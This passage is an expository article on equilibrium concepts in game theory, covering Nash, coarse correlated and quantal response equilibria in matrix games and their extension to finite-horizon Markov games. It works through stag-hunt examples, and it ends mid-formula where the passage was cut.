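# Equilibrium in finite-horizon Markov games with risk-averse players: extending concepts from matrix games to policies

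## What is an equilibrium in a game played once?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant, called a player, gets a result that depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. In the simplest case, a matrix game, all players act once, at the same time, and their joint choice determines what each receives. A Markov game, or stochastic game, runs for several steps, and its players share a state, such as the positions of two robots in a warehouse. At each step, the state and the players' joint action determine their immediate rewards and the probability of each possible next state. The game has a finite horizon if the number of steps is set beforehand.

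An equilibrium is, roughly, a way of playing that no player would want to change alone. Economists and mathematicians developed the main versions of this idea for matrix games, and much of the theory of Markov games consists of attempts to extend them. Some definitions and proofs carry over almost unchanged, while others fail or lead to computations that nobody knows how to do in reasonable time. Risk aversion adds to the difficulty because there is more than one way to define it over several steps. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, proposed an equilibrium for players who are both risk-averse and imperfect at optimising. They proved that learning algorithms can find it efficiently in all matrix games and all finite-horizon Markov games, for a wide range of degrees of these two traits. Their concept builds on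 older ones that are easiest to understand in a game played once.

### Players, payoffs and mixed strategies

A matrix game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players prefer larger payoffs. In a two-player game, each player's payoffs can be written as a matrix. Player 1's matrix R₁ has a row for each of her actions and a column for each of her opponent's.

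The stag hunt is a standard example. It comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who must each decide whether to stay at their post for a stag or chase a passing hare. The payoffs here are from Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*. A hunter who chases the hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets 0. Each cell below lists player 1's payoff first.

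| Player 1 / Player 2 | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

So R₁ has the rows (4, 0) and (3, 3).

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy π₁ is a list of probabilities, one for each of player 1's actions, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. If the players randomise independently of each other, player 1's expected payoff is

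π₁ᵀR₁π₂ = Σₐ Σ_b π₁(a) R₁(a, b) π₂(b),

where the raised T turns the column of probabilities π₁ into a row so that the matrix product makes sense. Player 2's expected payoff is π₂ᵀR₂π₁, with her own actions as the rows of R₂. The stag hunt treats both players alike, so R₂ = R₁. If player 1 chooses Stag with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 expects 4pq + 3(1 − p). Two players who each toss a fair coin expect 2.5, which is less than the 3 that Hare guarantees.

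The idea is the same with more players. Let Uᵢ(π) be player i's expected payoff when all players randomise independently according to π, and let π₋ᵢ be the strategies of everyone except i.

### Nash equilibrium

A joint strategy π* is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone:

Uᵢ(π*ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative πᵢ.

We only need to check pure alternatives, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its actions. For the same reason, a player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions she mixes.

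The stag hunt has three equilibria. If her opponent chooses Stag with probability q, a player's expected payoff is 4q from Stag and 3 from Hare, so Stag is better if q > 3/4 and Hare is better if q < 3/4. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. At q = 3/4 she is indifferent, so any mixture is equally good for her, including choosing Stag with probability 3/4, which makes her opponent indifferent too. In the third equilibrium, both players use this mixture. Each player's expected payoff is then only 3, compared with 4 when both hunt stag, and with probability 3/8 one hunter waits for the stag alone.

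The definition does not single out one of the three equilibria. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will hunt hare, since Stag's expected payoff is then only 2. She is not risk-averse in the sense used later, because she is maximising her expected payoff under a very uncertain belief. Game theorists call (Hare, Hare) the risk-dominant equilibrium. The players need some trust in each other to reach the better equilibrium, (Stag, Stag).

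John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite matrix game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. His argument is short and its pattern returns for almost every other concept in this subject. Take any joint strategy π, and for each action a of player i let gᵢ(a) be the amount by which a would beat her present expected payoff, or zero if it would not. Now shift probability towards the actions with a positive gain:

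π′ᵢ(a) = (πᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)).

This rule continuously maps each joint strategy to a joint strategy. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point it maps to itself. At a fixed point, every player uses at least one action that does no better than her average, because an average cannot lie below all of its parts. That action has g = 0, so the formula divides its probability by 1 + Σgᵢ. The probability stays the same only if Σgᵢ = 0, which means that no action offers her a gain. Since this holds for every player, the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium.

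The proof does not show how to find that point. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game is PPAD-hard and is also in PPAD, so calling a problem PPAD-hard means that it is at least as hard as finding such an equilibrium.

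The more familiar label NP-complete does not fit because it applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes (*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011). The two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even if we accept a small error, letting each player still gain up to 1/poly(n) by changing strategy, where n is the number of actions (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018). Larger errors can be achieved efficiently. According to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, the best efficient algorithm for two players leaves neither more than about 0.31 to gain when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Below some fixed positive error, no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the PPAD-ETH conjecture holds. Two 2026 preprints,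 one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, report refutations of the better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture, but Deng and colleagues note that these results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium and regret

One way round the difficulty is to ask for less. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution μ and tells each player her part of it. Before the draw, each player decides whether to follow the mediator or to commit to some fixed action instead. If nobody gains by committing, μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE:

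Σₐ μ(a) Rᵢ(a) ≥ Σₐ μ(a) Rᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every fixed action a′ᵢ.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition. The main difference, according to *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013), is that a Nash equilibrium has to be a product distribution, meaning that players randomise independently.

For example, if both hunters see a fair coin toss and hunt stag on heads and hare on tails, each expects 3.5. A hunter who commits to Stag before the toss, while the other follows the coin, expects 2, and one who commits to Hare gets 3, so following the coin is a CCE. The hunters cannot reproduce this without the shared coin. If each independently chooses Stag half the time, their choices differ half the time and each expects only 2.5. A biased coin also works. If it lands heads with probability w, following it gives an expected payoff of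 3 + w, while committing to Stag gives 4w and committing to Hare gives 3, neither of which is ever more. Varying w therefore gives a continuum of CCE, whereas the stag hunt has only three Nash equilibria.

The appeal of CCE is that simple learning rules lead to them. Let the players repeat the same matrix game T times, and let a(t) be the joint action in round t. Player i's regret for an action k is

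(1/T) Σₜ [Rᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ(t)) − Rᵢ(a(t))],

the average amount she would have gained by playing k in every round while the others' choices stayed as they were. Suppose that over four rounds each of the four cells of the stag hunt comes up once. Player 1 has earned 4, 0, 3 and 3, an average of 2.5. Always playing Hare would have brought 3, so her regret for Hare is 0.5; her regret for Stag is −0.5. A learning rule is no-regret if the largest of these numbers goes to zero or below in the long run whatever the opponents do. Regret matching, a rule due to Hart and Mas-Colell, achieves this by choosing each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, and here it would choose Hare in round five.

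A player who always plays the best response to the opponent's past record can still have lasting regret. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a coordination game in which two such players who start out mismatched always switch actions at the same time. They stay mismatched forever and earn zero in every round, and their regret stays above 0.58.

The link between regret and CCE follows almost directly from their definitions. Let μ be the share of rounds in which each joint action occurred. Then player i's regret for k is the right-hand side of the CCE condition minus the left-hand side, with k as the fixed action. If all players use no-regret rules, every such difference ends up at or below zero, and μ approaches the set of CCE. The players need no mediator, because their actions become correlated through their shared history.

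This guarantees only that the record approaches the set, not that it settles on any one point of it, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk stress that the set is typically large. It can even contain distributions that put all their weight on strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that some other action beats against every choice of the opponent. In their example, two players try to match on A or B, and each earns 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Each option has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, that matches in the same way but lowers its user's payoff by c > 0. If a fair coin sends both players to A⁻ or both to B⁻, each earns 1 − c. A player who commits to A instead earns only 1/2, since the opponent is on the B side half the time. The coin is therefore a CCE for any c up to 1/2, even though A⁻ and B⁻ are strictly dominated.

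Mazumdar and colleagues give this as one reason for looking beyond CCE. The objection applies more to the set of CCE than to no-regret learners, because Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also prove that in two-player games a broad family of no-regret rules, including regret matching, drops strictly dominated actions in the long run. And in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' separate action frequencies in any CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

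### Quantal response

Nash equilibrium also assumes that players optimise perfectly. In the stag hunt, a hunter should always choose Stag if she believes q = 0.76 and never if she believes q = 0.74. People in experiments do not behave like this. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced the best response with a quantal response, a continuous rule that turns a player's expected payoffs into action probabilities, with higher probabilities for better actions. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a joint strategy in which every player's mixture is her quantal response to the expected payoffs that the others' mixtures produce. Because the responses are continuous, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that at least one QRE exists.

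The most common quantal response follows from a small change in what the player maximises. Let x(a) be the expected payoff of action a, and add to the player's expected payoff ε times the entropy of her mixture, a measure of how spread out it is:

maximise Σₐ π(a) x(a) − ε Σₐ π(a) ln π(a), subject to Σₐ π(a) = 1.

In the notation of Mazumdar and colleagues the player maximises expected payoff minus εν(π), where ν is a convex function called the regulariser. Entropy corresponds to the choice ν(π) = Σₐ π(a) ln π(a). For ε > 0 the objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) equal to a common multiplier λ gives

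x(a) − ε(ln π(a) + 1) = λ,

so ln π(a) equals x(a)/ε plus a constant that is the same for every action. The probabilities must add up to 1, and this leaves the logit rule:

π(a) = exp(x(a)/ε) / Σ_b exp(x(b)/ε).

The number ε measures how bounded the player's rationality is. As ε approaches zero, the rule becomes a best response, and as ε grows, the player comes closer to choosing at random.

A hunter who believes the other will choose Stag half the time expects a payoff of 2 from Stag and 3 from Hare. With ε = 1, she chooses Stag with probability e²/(e² + e³) = 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Her expected payoff plus entropy is then 3.31, compared with 3.19 for an even mixture and 3 for always choosing Hare. With ε = 0.25, the probability of Stag falls to 0.018, and with ε = 10, it rises to 0.475.

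In equilibrium, each player's belief must also be correct. Both players choose Stag with the same probability q in every logit QRE of this game, so q must solve q = 1/(1 + exp((3 − 4q)/ε)).

| ε | Probability of Stag in each logit QRE |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.472 |
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.000006, 0.867 and 0.972 |
| towards 0 | 0, 3/4 and 1 |

With enough noise, the stag hunt has one logit QRE. Two more appear somewhere below ε = 0.3, and as ε goes to zero the three approach the game's three Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that limits of logit QRE as the noise vanishes are always Nash equilibria, and that in almost all games, following the logit QRE continuously from very large ε down to zero selects a single Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, that path ends with both players hunting hare.

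McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from a range of experiments, but later evidence on it is mixed. The logit rule also describes a player who best-responds after independent, identically distributed noise is added to each of her payoffs. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) argues that this assumption about the noise can make predictions differ substantially from observed behaviour. Mazumdar and colleagues cite experiments on simple games in which noise alone does not explain how people play, and adding risk aversion improves the fit.

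They also object that no known class of QRE can be computed efficiently in every game, because the amount of noise that makes the problem easy depends on the game's payoffs and number of actions. In the logit rule, for example, only the ratio x(a)/ε matters. If every payoff in the stag hunt is multiplied by four, so that the stag is worth 16 and the hare 12, players with ε = 1 have the same three equilibria as players with ε = 0.25 in the original game.

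## What is a Markov game, and how much is a policy worth to each player?

The stag hunt ends after one round, so if one hunter leaves her post to catch a hare, the other loses only one stag. In other situations, the damage often lasts longer. If two fishing crews empty a bay this year, both will catch less next year, whichever crew took more. A Markov game models such situations with a state that all the players share and that their joint actions change.

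Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games have two players with exactly opposed interests and no fixed last step. Play has some chance of stopping at every step, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in its article *Stochastic game*. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending Shapley's existence result to many players and to general-sum games, in which the players' interests may conflict fully, partly or not at all.

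A finite-horizon general-sum Markov game, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, has these parts:

- n players and a horizon of H steps;
- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions for each player, where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) stands for the joint action;
- a reward Rᵢₕ(s, a) that player i receives if the players choose a in state s at step h;
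- a probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ after they do so.

At each step, the players see the current state, choose their actions at the same time and collect their rewards. The game then moves to the next state, and it ends after step H. The probability of the next state depends on the current state, the joint action and the step, but not on earlier states or actions. This is the Markov property, which gives the model its name. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game.

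Each player i has their own rewards, but all players share the same state and transition probabilities. (Mazumdar and colleagues index the transition probabilities by player when they list the parts of the model, but drop the index when they use the probabilities.) Each player therefore affects both the others' current rewards and the state in which they all play next.

Papers also differ in how they scale rewards. Chen and colleagues let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so a player can earn up to H in total. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) caps each reward at 1/H, so the total is at most 1. In a ten-step game, an error of 0.1 is a hundredth of the largest possible total on the first scale and a tenth on the second.

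### The two-step stag hunt

The smallest interesting example has two steps. The hunters begin in a state called Start, where they play the stag hunt with the same payoffs as before: 4 each if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare. Their joint action also affects whether the game moves to the state Rich or the state Poor for the second step. The probability of moving to Rich is 0.9 if both hunt stag and 0.5 after any other joint action.

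In Rich, the hunters play the stag hunt once more. In Poor, all payoffs are 0 and their choices make no difference.

The probability of Rich is 0.9 if both players hunt stag at Start and 0.5 if either chases the hare. Player 1 can therefore lower the probability for both players by chasing the hare when player 2 hunts stag, but she cannot raise it when player 2 chases the hare.

### Markov, history-dependent and stationary policies

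A policy is a strategy for a Markov game that covers every situation that might come up. In a Markov policy, the probability πᵢₕ(aᵢ | s) that player i chooses action aᵢ depends only on the current state s and step h. A history-dependent policy can also depend on earlier states and actions. For example, a hunter might decide to hunt stag in Rich only if the other hunter hunted stag at Start. No Markov policy can do this, because the game can reach Rich after any joint action.

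There are many more history-dependent policies than Markov ones. Without randomising, a hunter has 2³ = 8 Markov policies, since she picks one of two actions in each of Start, Rich and Poor. A history-dependent policy picks an action for each of the eight possible histories at the second step, since each of the four joint actions can be followed by Rich or Poor. Together with the choice at Start, this makes nine decisions and 2⁹ = 512 policies.

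The number also depends on what players can observe. Anagnostides and colleagues include everyone's actions in the history. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), a player's history contains the states but only her own actions and rewards. Under that definition, a hunter who caught a hare at Start would not know what the other hunter did, because the hare is worth 3 either way.

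A stationary policy uses the same probabilities in a given state at every step. With a finite horizon, this can lower a player's payoff, because the best action can depend on how many steps are left. Suppose we treat Start and Rich as one state, since their payoffs are the same, and player 2 hunts stag with probability 0.6 at both steps. At the last step, Stag gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.4 and Hare gives 3, so she should hunt hare. At the first step, her choice also affects the probability of reaching Rich, where she can expect 3. Hunting stag raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Stag is then worth 2.4 + 0.74 × 3 = 4.62 in total and Hare is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so she should hunt stag.

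Her best policy is therefore to hunt stag first and hare second, although the state and her opponent's behaviour are the same both times. The best stationary policy is to hunt hare both times, which gives her 4.5. Giving the states at different steps different names, as with Start and Rich, includes the step in the state, so a stationary policy can then depend on the step. In Shapley's games, a player in a given state has the same prospects at every step, and both players have stationary optimal strategies.

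### Product and correlated policies

A joint policy π describes how all the players act together. It is a product policy if they randomise independently of one another:

πₕ(a | s) = π₁ₕ(a₁ | s) × … × πₙₕ(aₙ | s) for every state s, step h and joint action a.

Otherwise the policy is correlated, as when both hunters watch the same fair coin toss and hunt stag on heads and hare on tails. A correlated policy is still Markov if the distribution of joint actions depends only on the state and step.

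As in matrix games, a Nash equilibrium must be a product policy, but a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be. Over several steps, how long the players keep using the same coin also matters. To see why, we need a way to measure what a policy is worth.

### The value of a policy

A policy has no value on its own, because a player's rewards and the next state also depend on what the others do. Values therefore belong to joint policies, and each player has her own. For a risk-neutral player, who cares only about her expected total payoff, the value of state s at step h is

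Vᵢₕ(π; s) = E[Rᵢₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + … + Rᵢ_H(s_H, a_H) | sₕ = s],

where E is the expected value if everyone follows π. The action value Qᵢₕ(π; s, a) is the same expectation when the players choose the joint action a at step h and follow π from the next step on. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) use both definitions in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, an earlier version of their paper, before they introduce risk.

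We could compute these values by listing every possible course of the game, but the list soon becomes too long. With two states, four joint actions and ten steps, it has more than 500 million entries. The alternative is to work backwards. If the players choose a in state s, player i receives Rᵢₕ(s, a) immediately. The game then moves to state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). If π is Markov, what happens from there on depends only on s′ and the step, so her expected payoff from the remaining steps is just the value of s′ at step h + 1. Averaging over the possible next states gives

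Qᵢₕ(π; s, a) = Rᵢₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vᵢₕ₊₁(π; s′), summed over all next states s′.

To get the value of s, we average over the joint actions that π might produce:

Vᵢₕ(π; s) = Σ πₕ(a | s) Qᵢₕ(π; s, a), summed over all joint actions a.

These are the Bellman equations for a fixed joint policy. After the last step, all values are 0, so the action values at step H are the rewards. These action values give the state values at step H, which give the action values at step H − 1, and so on back to step 1. In the ten-step game, this means computing only 80 action values per player.

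The derivation relies on the fact that averaging over the next state, and then over everything that follows it, gives the same expected value as averaging over whole courses of the game at once. Not every risk measure has this property, so risk aversion over several steps needs its own definition.

As an example, let both hunters choose Stag with probability 0.9 in every state, independently of each other. We start at the end. In Poor, the value is 0. In Rich, both hunt stag with probability 0.81, and player 1 hunts hare with probability 0.1, so her value is

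0.81 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.54.

At Start, her expected immediate reward is also 3.54. The probability of reaching Rich is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.824, so the policy's total value is

3.54 + 0.824 × 3.54 ≈ 6.46.

Player 2's value is the same, since the hunters have the same payoffs and use the same policy. Actual payoffs vary widely around this average. A hunter catches her share of two stags and gets 8 with probability 0.59, and she gets nothing with probability of about 0.05. Unlike a risk-neutral player, a risk-averse player minds this variation.

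### Action values as a payoff matrix

At a fixed state and step, player i's action values form a table with one entry for each joint action, like the payoffs of a matrix game. Mazumdar and colleagues arrange this table as a matrix with a row for each of player i's actions and a column for each combination of the others' actions. Together, the players' tables define the stage game. If there are two players and they randomise independently, player 1's value is π₁ᵀQ₁π₂, which is the matrix-game formula for expected payoff with Q₁ in place of R₁.

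This idea dates from the beginning of the field. Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* likewise describes the operator behind Shapley's theory in terms of a game played once, where each payoff includes an amount for the state the players reach.

Unlike the payoffs of an ordinary matrix game, action values depend on what the players will do later. The table below shows this for player 1 at Start, with her own action first in each pair. The last row shows the minimum probability of player 2 hunting stag at Start that makes Stag as good for player 1 as Hare.

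| Joint action at Start | Reward only | Both hunt hare in Rich | Both hunt stag in Rich with probability 0.9 | Both hunt stag in Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4 | 6.70 | 7.19 | 7.60 |
| Stag, Hare | 0 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Hare, Stag | 3 | 4.50 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
| Hare, Hare | 3 | 4.50 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
| Probability needed | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

To hunt stag in a single stag hunt, player 1 needs to be at least 75% sure that the other hunter will too. When a second hunt follows, she needs to be only a little over 50% sure, because hunting stag together also makes the hunters more likely to reach Rich. The better she expects them to do in Rich, the less sure she needs to be at Start.

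The third column of numbers also shows how one player's choice affects the other's future. Suppose player 2 hunts stag at Start and player 1 switches from Stag to Hare. Player 2 loses 4 immediately. The probability of Rich also falls by 0.4, which lowers her expected future payoff by 0.4 × 3.54 ≈ 1.42. Player 1's expected future payoff falls by the same amount, and she loses 1 immediately because a hare is worth 1 less than her share of a stag.

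The stage game can be asymmetric even when the players' rewards are symmetric. Suppose that in Rich, player 1 will always hunt stag and player 2 will always hunt hare. Rich is then worth 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. At Start, player 1 has no reason to care about the future and still needs to be 75% sure that her partner will hunt stag before she does so herself, whereas player 2 needs to be only 58% sure. We therefore have to know how the players will behave in Rich before we can write down the game at Start.

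The tables grow quickly with the number of players. Ten players with four actions each have more than a million joint actions in every state. *V-Learning* (2021) gives this growth as a reason to store only the state values, which take one number per player for each state and step.

### When the players keep using the same coin

The backward recursion also works for correlated Markov policies, such as one in which the hunters toss a new shared coin at each step. Rich is then worth 3.5 to each of them. They reach it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the policy is worth 3.5 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 5.95. If each hunter tossed her own coin instead, the value would be only 4.

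Now suppose they toss one coin at Start and follow it at both steps. On heads, they hunt stag twice and expect 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. On tails, they hunt hare twice and expect 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. The average is 6.05, slightly more than with a new coin at each step, because after heads they are more likely to reach Rich and also expect a higher payoff there. Given that they have reached Rich, the coin landed heads with probability 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, so their expected payoff there is about 3.64 instead of 3.5.

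This policy is not Markov, because the hunters' behaviour in Rich depends on a coin they tossed earlier. Rich is worth 4 to them after heads and 3 after tails, so no single value of Rich gives the right action values at Start. The recursion still works if the state also records how the coin landed.

Policies of this kind are common in the theory. For example, *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) lets the players draw a shared random seed at the beginning and use it throughout the game. The hunters' single coin flip gives an even mixture of two product policies, "always hunt stag" and "always hunt hare". Such mixtures arise naturally from learning. If players try a sequence of product policies, picking one at random and following it to the end gives a correlated policy.

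A player's best choice can also depend on when the players see the result of the coin. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which player 1 can either stop with a payoff of 5/4 or enter a second game. There, both players want to match, but player 1 gets 2 from one match and 1 from the other. A fair coin decides which match they will play. If she sees the coin only after entering, her expected payoff from entering is 3/2, so she should enter. If she sees it beforehand, she should enter when the match would give her 2 and stop when it would give her 1, which raises her expected payoff to 13/8.

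## What does equilibrium mean when a strategy is a whole policy?

In a matrix game, each player asks whether some other strategy would pay her more. In a Markov game she asks the same about whole policies, so the definition of Nash equilibrium barely changes. Suppose the players are risk-neutral and the game starts in state s₁. A product policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ₁(π*; s₁) ≥ Vᵢ₁(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ; s₁) for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ.

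The alternative a player could switch to can be any policy, including a history-dependent one. In the two-step stag hunt, for example, both hunters hunting stag in every state is a Nash equilibrium that gives each an expected payoff of 7.6.

### Equilibrium in every state

This condition concerns only the total payoff from s₁, so it does not constrain what the players would do in states they never reach. Suppose player 1 first chooses between staying at home, which gives each player 3.5, and going to Rich, where the two play a single stag hunt. Her policy is to stay at home, but to hunt stag if she reaches Rich. Player 2's policy is to hunt hare in Rich.

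This is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 would get at most 3 by going out, because player 2 hunts hare, and player 2's choice has no effect while player 1 stays at home. In Rich, however, player 1 could get 3 instead of 0 by hunting hare, and player 2 could get 4 instead of 3 by hunting stag.

A Markov perfect equilibrium rules this out. It is a product Markov policy π* that satisfies

Vᵢₕ(π*; s) ≥ Vᵢₕ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ; s) for every player i, every alternative πᵢ, every state s and every step h.

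The name comes from economics. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In a finite-horizon Markov game, the current state and step contain all of this information. In the example with the home, the hunters must now play one of the three equilibria of the stag hunt in Rich. If both hunt stag there, player 1 goes out and gets 4. In the other two equilibria, Rich is worth only 3 to her, so she stays at home.

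In the two-step stag hunt, the two definitions agree for Markov policies. The game reaches Rich with probability at least 0.5 whatever the hunters do at Start, so anyone who could gain in Rich could also gain overall, and there is nothing to gain in Poor. The definitions differ again if we allow small errors. A player who could gain 3 in a state reached with probability 0.01 loses only 0.03 in expected total payoff by forgoing that gain. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) define both versions in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* and point out a practical difference for coarse correlated equilibria. If the players know the game, they can easily compute an equilibrium that holds in every state, but they cannot learn one just by playing from the start, because some states may almost never come up.

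### When it helps to remember the past

There are far more history-dependent policies than Markov ones, so checking every alternative looks much harder than it is. If the other players use Markov policies, a player gains nothing from remembering the past. To see why, fix the others' policies and average over their actions:

R̄ᵢₕ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢₕ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢₕ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

P̄ᵢₕ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢₕ(a₋ᵢ | s) Pₕ(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

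where both sums run over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. These are the rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process in which player i is the only player. At the last step, the expected reward from each action depends only on the state, so one action is best there whatever happened before. The value of each last-step state is then also independent of the past, and the same reasoning applies to the step before it, and so on back to the start. As Daskalakis and colleagues note, the best response among all history-dependent policies is therefore Markov, and it does not even need to randomise.

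Suppose player 2 chooses Stag with probability 0.9 in every state. In Rich, Stag is then worth 3.6 to player 1 and Hare is worth 3. If she hunts stag at Start, she reaches Rich with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so her expected total is 3.6 + 0.86 × 3.6 ≈ 6.70. If she hunts hare at Start, it is 3 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 4.8. Always hunting stag is therefore at least as good as any of her 512 deterministic history-dependent policies. If she also chose Stag with probability 0.9 in every state, she would get only 6.46, so the joint policy in which both players do this is not an equilibrium.

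The argument fails if the other players remember the past. Suppose player 2 hunts stag at Start with probability 0.6, and hunts stag in Rich only if both hunters did so at Start. Player 1 should then hunt stag at Start and match player 2's action in Rich, which is worth 5.16. Her best Markov policy is worth 4.62.

This means players who all remember the past can have equilibria that Markov policies cannot reproduce. Suppose each hunter can take an extra portion of their shared food before a single stag hunt, which raises her own payoff by 0.5 and reduces the other's by 1. The hunters agree to leave the food alone, and to hunt stag if both do so and hare otherwise. Each gets 4 by keeping to the agreement, but only 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 by taking the food. The threat to hunt hare is credible because hunting hare together is an equilibrium of the hunt. With Markov policies, the hunters' choices at the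 hunt cannot depend on who took the food, so both take it and each gets at most 4 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.5.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris describe how much such punishments enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes in repeated games. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, state that a player gains no advantage from considering the history of play. This is true when she is responding to Markov opponents, but the hunters' agreement shows that it is not true of equilibria in general.

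### One-step deviations

Even among Markov policies, there are usually too many alternatives to check one by one. By the one-step deviation principle, however, a product Markov policy π is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing her action probabilities at a single state and step while keeping the rest of her policy. Equivalently, the players' action probabilities at every state and step must form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game whose payoffs are the action values Qᵢₕ(π; s, a).

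One direction is immediate, since a one-step deviation is one of the alternatives the definition covers. To prove the other direction, suppose no one-step deviation from π raises the deviating player's value. Let Vₕ(s) be player i's value under π, and let Wₕ(s) be her value if she switches to another Markov policy π′ᵢ while the others keep π₋ᵢ. We want to show that Wₕ(s) ≤ Vₕ(s) in every state at every step.

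After the last step, both values are 0. Now assume that Wₕ₊₁(s′) ≤ Vₕ₊₁(s′) for every next state s′. With E for the average over the joint action when player i uses π′ᵢ and the others use π₋ᵢ, we have

Wₕ(s) = E[Rᵢₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Wₕ₊₁(s′)]

≤ E[Rᵢₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

≤ Vₕ(s).

The second line replaces each future value with one at least as large. In that line, player i deviates at step h and then returns to π. By assumption, this one-step deviation is worth no more than Vₕ(s). Working backwards to step 1 completes the proof. Player i cannot do better with a history-dependent policy, because some Markov policy is always a best response to Markov opponents.

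The check has to include states that the players never reach. Suppose player 1 stays at home for 3.5, as in the earlier hunting example, but in Rich she would hunt hare while player 2 would hunt stag. Going out and hunting hare would give her only 3, and changing her choice in Rich has no effect while she stays at home. No single change therefore improves her total payoff from the start, but going out and hunting stag would give her 4. We can detect the problem by looking at Rich on its own, where switching from Hare to Stag raises her payoff from 3 to 4.

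This greatly reduces the number of comparisons. With 10 states, 10 steps and 4 actions, there are 100 combinations of state and step, so each player has at most 400 comparisons to make. Games without a last step need an extra condition. *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining* (Manea, 2016) requires that events in the distant future make very little difference to payoffs.

Replacing W with V relies on monotonicity, which means that if the value of a later state rises, the value of the present state cannot fall. This holds for expected payoffs because probabilities are never negative. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2023) builds a general theory of dynamic programming, which solves multi-step problems by assigning values to future states. The theory requires the rule that computes present values from later ones to be "order preserving", which is the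 same property. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) also calls monotonicity fundamental.

Monotonicity matters here because it does not require players to care only about averages. One of Stachurski and Sargent's examples replaces the expected future value with

(1/θ) ln Σ P(s′) exp(θV(s′)),

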